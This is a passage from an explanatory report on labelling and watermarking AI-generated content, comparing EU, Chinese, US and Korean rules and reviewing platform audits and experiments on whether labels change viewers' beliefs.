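The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the lower of the two applies, so a shop with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authorities.

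### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 50 sets out what marks must achieve, but not which technique to use. To help with that, six independent experts drafted a voluntary code for the Commission, with more than 187 participants involved, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the board of national representatives judged the code adequate, so companies that sign and follow it have a recognised way to show that they comply with Article 50.

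Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that no single technique is yet good enough for most content. Signatories therefore add both an invisible watermark and, where the file format supports it, digitally signed metadata. A company may use just one technique if it can prove that the result is at least as good. The IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for news media, notes that only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name C2PA.

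The marks should survive compression, cropping, screenshots and filming of the screen, as far as technically feasible. The code doesn't set a maximum error rate. Until there are recognised benchmarks, companies test against their own, so two signatories could both report "low" error rates and mean very different things.

Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* (2026) stresses that a provider doesn't comply if it marks its output but offers no way to detect the mark. Under the code, signatories offer detection free of charge, and to the general public if the public may see the content. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never journalists, fact-checkers, researchers or regulators. Users can also download a signed copy of the detection result, which could help the owner of a 3D marketplace justify removing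 a seller's video.

At present, someone with a suspicious clip may have to try one company's detector after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together in at least one of these ways:

- a standard connection that lets software send a query to the right company's detector
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a shared detector that any signatory can join
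- another solution that works comparably well

A signpost would be especially useful to a marketplace, which could read it and then run only one detector. But it would be another signal that has to survive editing, and it wouldn't appear on meshes, which are outside the marking duty.

Under the code, deepfake labels should be icons that contain the letters "AI" and are visible without clicking. The Commission offers free ones. Videos should show the icon at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, because viewers may join late or see only a clip. The suggested position is the top right corner of an image or video, but the code has no specific instructions for scenes that viewers can walk around. In those scenes, an icon fixed to the headset's display would stay in view, while a sign on a virtual wall could end up behind the visitor.

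The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the code by 18 November 2026, and 103 of them had signed the part for providers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the avatar company Synthesia signed the provider part. World Labs, HeyGen and ElevenLabs were not on the list. These three companies can comply in other ways, but they must explain how and may face more questions from regulators.

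### What the games industry asked for

In May 2026 the European Commission (2026) consulted on its draft guidelines. Video Games Europe, the industry's trade association, replied that players know game worlds are simulated, so games carry little risk of deception and should be outside Article 50 altogether. It also pointed out that the Commission had used AI-enabled video games as an example of minimal-risk AI.

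| What Video Games Europe wanted | What the final texts contain |
|---|---|
| Exclude AI-enabled games from Article 50 | No general exclusion, but fictitious forests and castles in games are not deepfakes |
| Say whether the "output" is the asset, the rendered frame, the session or the whole game | The output is the final form of each generated asset, and a rendered frame is outside the marking duty |
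| Waive marking of live content if it is infeasible or adds little transparency | Waiver only if marking is infeasible and users know the content is AI |
| Treat wearing a headset as a sign that AI interaction is obvious | Rejected for realistic avatars in virtual reality |
| Limit deepfakes to subjects that actually exist | Subjects that could plausibly exist still count |
| Allow disclosure in the end credits | The code lists end credits as an example, but disclosure must come by first exposure |

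The association's textual argument was good, because "existing" doesn't usually mean "plausible". But the Commission's interpretation fits the purpose of the law better, because an invented customer can mislead a buyer as easily as a copy of a real one.

Its argument about headsets is weaker. Someone who puts on a headset knows that the room is artificial, but not whether a human controls the figure in it. The claim that players know a game is fiction doesn't cover people who see clips outside the game, so a mark in the video is useful even if players don't need one.

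The guidelines are unclear on end credits. According to Video Games Europe, the draft said that disclosure in the end credits did not comply, and the final version omits that sentence. But the final version still requires disclosure by the time of first exposure, and credits shown after a film come too late for that. A notice on the opening screen or in the game's description would be safer for a studio.

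### China names virtual scenes and digital humans

China's 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", the regulators' term for generated and altered media, explicitly cover digital characters and virtual scenes that software creates by 3D reconstruction or simulation. They took effect in January 2023. A service that generates lifelike immersive scenes, faces or voices must add a prominent label if its output might confuse the public.

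The labelling measures that took effect on 1 September 2025 are more specific and require a prominent notice on the opening screen of a generated virtual scene. The provider may add further notices as the visitor moves around. Under these measures, the shop's showroom would need a notice even if it matched the real premises exactly.

Generated files also need a hidden record in their metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. The list of covered content is open-ended, so it could include a generated chair file. In principle, the measures could then cover meshes that the EU exempts, but metadata is easily lost when software converts or renders a file.

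China also requires platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden record and to tell viewers when content is AI-generated, or when they suspect that it is. Under Article 50, the EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks and help people find them.

China's internet regulator has proposed further rules for characters. A December 2025 draft covered AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional ties with users. An April 2026 draft proposed a prominent label for digital humans. The shop's avatar would fit the April draft better, since it answers questions about delivery and doesn't offer companionship. The final rules may differ.

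### California, New York and South Korea

California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. They must put a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and provide a free detection tool. The law calls the visible label a "manifest disclosure", which is unrelated to a C2PA manifest. An amendment in October 2025 moved the start date to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 also starts to apply, and added duties for large platforms from 2027.

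The Californian law doesn't mention 3D files, so it probably wouldn't require the shop's mesh to be marked either. It exempts services that offer only video games, films or interactive experiences that users didn't create. A conventional game would therefore be exempt, but a tool like Project Genie, where users generate the worlds, probably wouldn't be. The shop has no duties under this law.

A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer", meaning a digital figure that appears to be a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real performer. The shop's invented couple would need a disclosure, but the owner's avatar would not, because customers could recognise the owner. Real people's likenesses come under separate laws. Advertisements for games and films are exempt if the synthetic performer appears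 in the same way in the work itself. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, which are small sums for a large advertiser.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI services must tell users that AI produced the output and clearly identify sound, images and video that are hard to distinguish from reality. As in the EU, the notice for an artistic work can take a form that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment of it.

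Under government guidance, a notice in the interface can be enough for content that stays inside a service, such as a game or virtual world, but content that users can export needs its own label or mark. For streamed worlds, this is simpler than the EU's exception because the provider doesn't have to show that marking is infeasible. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

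## Do labels reach viewers, and do viewers act on them?

Seven weeks after the EU's transparency rules took effect, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026, *Drowning in AI Slop*) posted 17 AI-generated pictures and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube to see which ones the platforms would label. They made the files with ten popular generators, using similar prompts for a hyperrealistic person walking down a street. Fifteen of the files contained a machine-readable mark. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

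Earlier audits found worse results. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 (33%). For the March 2026 article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, an Indicator reporter posted more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
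|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |

Instagram's improvement is probably real, although the two audits used different files and the September audit tested only 17 uploads per platform, or eight for YouTube. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), Instagram in March seemed to check the older IPTC metadata field that Meta's own tools fill in, but not the C2PA manifests that Google and OpenAI attach. In September it labelled all four of the Google and OpenAI files.

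Many labels are missing because a platform fails to read the metadata that a generator writes. In March, LinkedIn read C2PA metadata but not the IPTC field, so it missed pictures from Meta's generator. Pinterest checked both but couldn't interpret Google's more complicated manifests. The IPTC suggests that every generator write both kinds of metadata, which would take little effort.

None of the uploads was a recording of a generated world, but the results are relevant to such recordings because the SynthID watermark is the only mark a platform could find in a screen recording of a Genie 4 session. Rijsbosch and colleagues list both SynthID and a C2PA manifest among the marks in OpenAI's output, yet TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files. YouTube did not label the OpenAI video, although Google owns both YouTube and SynthID. These results suggest that platforms may not check for the watermark.

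Platforms also remove some of the marks in the files they receive. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found that most of the original metadata was gone, while the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools read had generally survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. The Washington Post posted one Sora video to eight platforms, and none kept the Content Credentials.

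### Labels on fakes that other people post

Researchers who upload a file straight from the generator leave its marks intact, but a fraudster may remove them. Rijsbosch and colleagues studied other people's posts. They collected 10,722 by searching for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", plus a few AI-related words, and examined 500 by hand. Among the 400 from the news and politics searches, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform label. With only 43 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The researchers counted a post as generated only when they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

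These posts had large audiences. Across all the deepfakes in the sample for which view counts were available, the median was 160,000 views.

Viewers can also miss a label that is there. Instagram and YouTube put some AI labels only in the post's description, which takes a tap or two to open. In the full collection, 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible, as were all of those on TikTok and X. If Instagram labelled 82% of the furniture shop's generated videos and showed 60% of those labels on the post itself, about half of the videos would have a label that viewers could see while scrolling. Creators' own notices are no more reliable. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a 2025 audit, found that TikTok users often disclosed AI use somewhere in a long string of hashtags.

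### Game stores and asset shops

Video platforms can at least look for a mark. Stores that sell games and 3D models mostly have to ask the seller.

Since early 2024, Valve, which runs Steam, the largest shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose generative AI in their games, and it shows the disclosure on the store page. VGC's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules* says that nearly 8,000 titles released in the first half of 2025 carried a disclosure, against about 1,000 in all of 2024. The first figure looks wrong as described, because Steam receives something like 19,000 new games a year and 8,000 would be most of six months' releases. It is more likely the total number of titles in the catalogue that had a disclosure by July 2025. Either way, the number rose steeply.

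Valve rewrote Steam's AI disclosure form in January 2026. The new wording, quoted in Hitmarker's *Valve has relaxed its rules for disclosing generative AI use*, excludes "efficiency gains" from AI-powered tools, so developers don't have to disclose using an AI coding assistant. It covers content that ships with the game and that players consume, such as artwork, sound, narrative and translation. PCGamesN's *Steam's new gen-AI declaration form focuses on what you actually see* reports that the form also covers store pages, community assets and marketing.

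For 3D assets, Steam's disclosure rule covers more than the EU's AI Act. The Act's marking duty exempts generated meshes, but Valve requires developers to disclose generated artwork that players see, such as an armchair in a game. But the notice covers the game as a whole, so a player can't tell from it whether AI made one chair or every character.

Worlds and dialogue that a model generates during play are harder for a store to review in advance. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* (2026) notes that Valve has added a button to Steam's in-game menu that lets players report illegal content from games that generate material live.

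Very little is known about false declarations. 80 Level's *Steam has clarified its rules on the use of AI* calls the rule mandatory but poorly enforced, and VGC reasons that more games contain generated content than declare it. This is almost certainly right, but nobody has a good estimate of the gap. VGC also cites a survey in which 52% of developers said that their companies use generative AI, but this figure can't be used to estimate the gap because much of that use would involve the kind of tool Valve no longer asks about.

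80 Level also reports that Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, which runs a rival store, thinks disclosure makes no sense. He argued that AI will soon be involved in making nearly all games, so a label on a game store would distinguish nothing. He made an exception for marketplaces where people license content and need to know what rights they are getting. Epic's own asset shop, Fab, asks sellers to tag generated products, and itch.io, a shop popular with independent developers, has required the same of asset sellers since November 2024. Sweeney's distinction is sensible for rights, but a store that dropped its label would prevent players from choosing to pay for a human artist's work instead.

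An asset shop's tag also depends on the seller's word, just as a manifest does when a seller signs a generated dragon as hand-sculpted.

### What a label does to belief

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw 12 imitation Instagram posts, mostly about politics. Six used real news photographs and six used AI-made or AI-altered pictures that had circulated online, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A third saw no labels. For the others, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, carried a label that read either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". All participants then judged whether the events pictured had really happened.

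Labels lowered those judgements by about 0.27 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a person in the middle of the group would drop to about the 39th percentile. Labels therefore have an effect, but many people who see one still believe the picture. The participants were young (31 on average) and well educated, and the posts lacked the like counts and account names that might outweigh a label in a real feed.

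In an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues (2025), which Pawelczyk and colleagues describe, every label reduced belief, but blunt labels such as "False" seemed to work better than neutral ones about how a picture was made. A store or platform can't justify a "False" label with a watermark alone, because the watermark shows only that a model was involved.

Viewers sometimes take "AI-generated" to mean "false". In their review of earlier work, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite evidence that AI labels can also lower belief in true claims accompanied by a generated picture. For example, a label could make viewers doubt a careful reconstruction of a Roman street made with an archaeologist's help. Some of the same studies also found that a deepfake keeps influencing viewers even after they have been warned about it.

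### Fakes without a label

If people get used to seeing labels on AI pictures, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues found such an effect, about one-fifth the size of the label's own effect. CISPA, a German information security research centre, reports the same pattern from a larger study it ran with two partners in Bochum. In that study, labels reduced belief in false posts but made unlabelled false posts seem truer. Ruhr University Bochum's *AI labels in practice* reports that the main experiment had 1,342 participants, and that people who had liked the idea of labels beforehand changed their minds when they had to use them.

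The numbers from the German experiment allow a rough estimate of when labelling does more good than harm. Let $p$ be the share of fakes that carry a label. The average change in belief across all fakes, in standard deviations, is

$$\Delta = -0.27\,p + 0.054\,(1-p)$$

where 0.054 is one-fifth of 0.27. The two terms cancel at $p = 1/6$, so labelling would reduce belief in fakes overall once platforms label more than about 17% of them. At the 33% that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for news and politics, $\Delta$ is about −0.05, a small net benefit.

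This rough sketch assumes that the boost to unlabelled pictures is the same size whatever share of fakes has a label, but participants in the experiment saw labels on half the fakes. It also treats all fakes as equally harmful. Someone who makes a fake Mark Carney advertisement has a strong reason to remove the marks, so most fakes that take people's savings will be unlabelled, and a labelling scheme makes those slightly more convincing.

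Platforms could label more content or tell people that a missing label means nothing, but there is little evidence yet for either approach. Another idea is to put a quality label on content with a verified origin, such as a photograph signed inside the camera, so that viewers have something positive to look for. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, discussed this alternative in its contribution to the EU's code. It would help with news photographs, but a furniture shop's honest video filmed on an old phone would have no quality label, and some customers would trust it less as a result.

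### Honest creators who lose by disclosing

The shop could lose customers if it labels its showroom video "AI" while a competitor says nothing. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which AI labels could reduce engagement with social media posts, and note that this discourages disclosure. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that readers considered news headlines less credible when they were labelled "AI-generated", even if the headlines were accurate, partly because readers assumed that no human had been involved.

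The largest recorded negative effect of disclosure involved a talking AI system, which is closer to the shop's avatar. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either a person or a chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as experienced staff when it didn't disclose what it was, but purchases fell by almost 80% when it disclosed this at the start of the call. The drop was smaller if the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before. The Commission wants the notice at the start, when it reduces sales most. People are far more used to talking to AI now than in 2019, so the drop may be much smaller today.

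Not all of this is unfair to the seller. A customer who becomes warier on learning that they are talking to an AI may be using the notice as intended. Sellers have a stronger complaint when a label makes people doubt accurate content, or when the label is wrong. Wrong labels are a worry because they can be hard to contest. In a review of platform policies, *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform has labelled human work as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove a label that its own detection software added, but not one based on firmer evidence such as C2PA metadata. Enforcement matters more than any of this to an honest seller, because disclosure is a disadvantage only while competitors can get away with not disclosing.

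More specific labels might also reduce the penalty. The EU offers one icon for content that AI generated completely and another for human-made content that AI modified. Its example of the second kind is a real photograph of an empty flat that AI has furnished. An estate agent would much rather use that icon than one that suggests the flat doesn't exist, and the buyer learns more from it.

PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes a practitioner's guide that cites 2026 research in which long disclosures, with tool names and accounts of human oversight, left readers with less trust than brief ones did.

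### Labels that people stop noticing

People may stop reading labels they see all day. AlgoSoc cites research suggesting that too much information can lead people to ignore warnings. Labels are already common in some places. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' collection, 34% of the Instagram posts had an AI label, though their searches deliberately included AI topics. In the news and politics searches, the share was 19% on Instagram and 1% on X.

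The experiments on belief can't show how quickly labels lose their effect as people see more of them. Participants in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study saw three labels in about ten minutes, while a person who uses Instagram every day might see thousands in a year. A label that shifts belief by 0.27 standard deviations when it is new may have a smaller effect after six months.

The usual reply is to label less content. The EU's rule mainly covers deepfakes and is much narrower than China's, which should make each label more meaningful. But it also leaves more generated content unlabelled, and someone has to decide which posts count as deepfakes. Rijsbosch and colleagues found this hard even with trained coders and the Commission's guidelines.

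### The EU's icon tests

The European Commission tested its icons with users before publishing them in June 2026. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* says the tests took place across EU member states and looked at whether people noticed the icons and found them clear. According to the Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content*, the basic icon, which shows only the letters "AI", did better on every measure with a text label such as "modified".

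The Commission's summary gives no sample size or scores, so the improvement could be large or trivial. Some improvement is plausible, since two letters in a corner don't explain whether AI wrote the script, cloned the voice or invented the room. Even if more people noticed and understood the icon, the results don't show whether those who saw "AI modified" were less likely to believe the content or buy the product.

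Under the code, a deployer can use the basic icon without words, even though that version did worse in the tests. One possible reason, which PPC Land attributes to the law firm Bird & Bird, is that a creator who has to write "generated" may weaken their own claim to copyright, because the word implies that no human was the author.

### Labels inside a scene

Nearly all of this evidence concerns flat posts that people look at for a few seconds. A visitor to a virtual showroom may spend twenty minutes there and can look in any direction.

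A headset such as Meta's Quest 3 shows about 110 degrees from side to side. If the shop hangs a notice on one wall and a visitor in the middle of the room looks around evenly, the notice is in view at most about 31% of the time ($110/360$). Furniture will hide it for some of that time, and the visitor may never go near enough to read it.

A notice fixed to the headset's display would stay in view, but designers tend to avoid this because an object that follows every head movement is distracting and can be uncomfortable. People are also most likely to stop noticing a label placed this way. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reported that the first draft of the EU's code would have kept the icon on screen throughout real-time video "where feasible", which is close to a fixed notice.

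A short spoken notice at the showroom's entrance would reach visitors whichever way they were facing. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that signatories can use audible disclosure. The shop would also need text for deaf visitors and anyone who had the sound off.

A permanent icon over a game's scenery would spoil the view and give most players information they already have. An "AI" tag on a character is more useful, and it can move with the character and appear only when a player is near.

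People who see a recording need the label to be in the recording itself. Under the code, as PPC Land summarises it, the icon should stay visible when someone downloads or reshares the content. If the shop's web page draws the notice on top of the showroom, a visitor's screenshot will include it, but a video that the owner exports from the generator won't. In a streamed world, the company's servers could draw the icon into every frame before sending it. They would have to do this after the model generates the frame, because Genie 4 tends to garble text.
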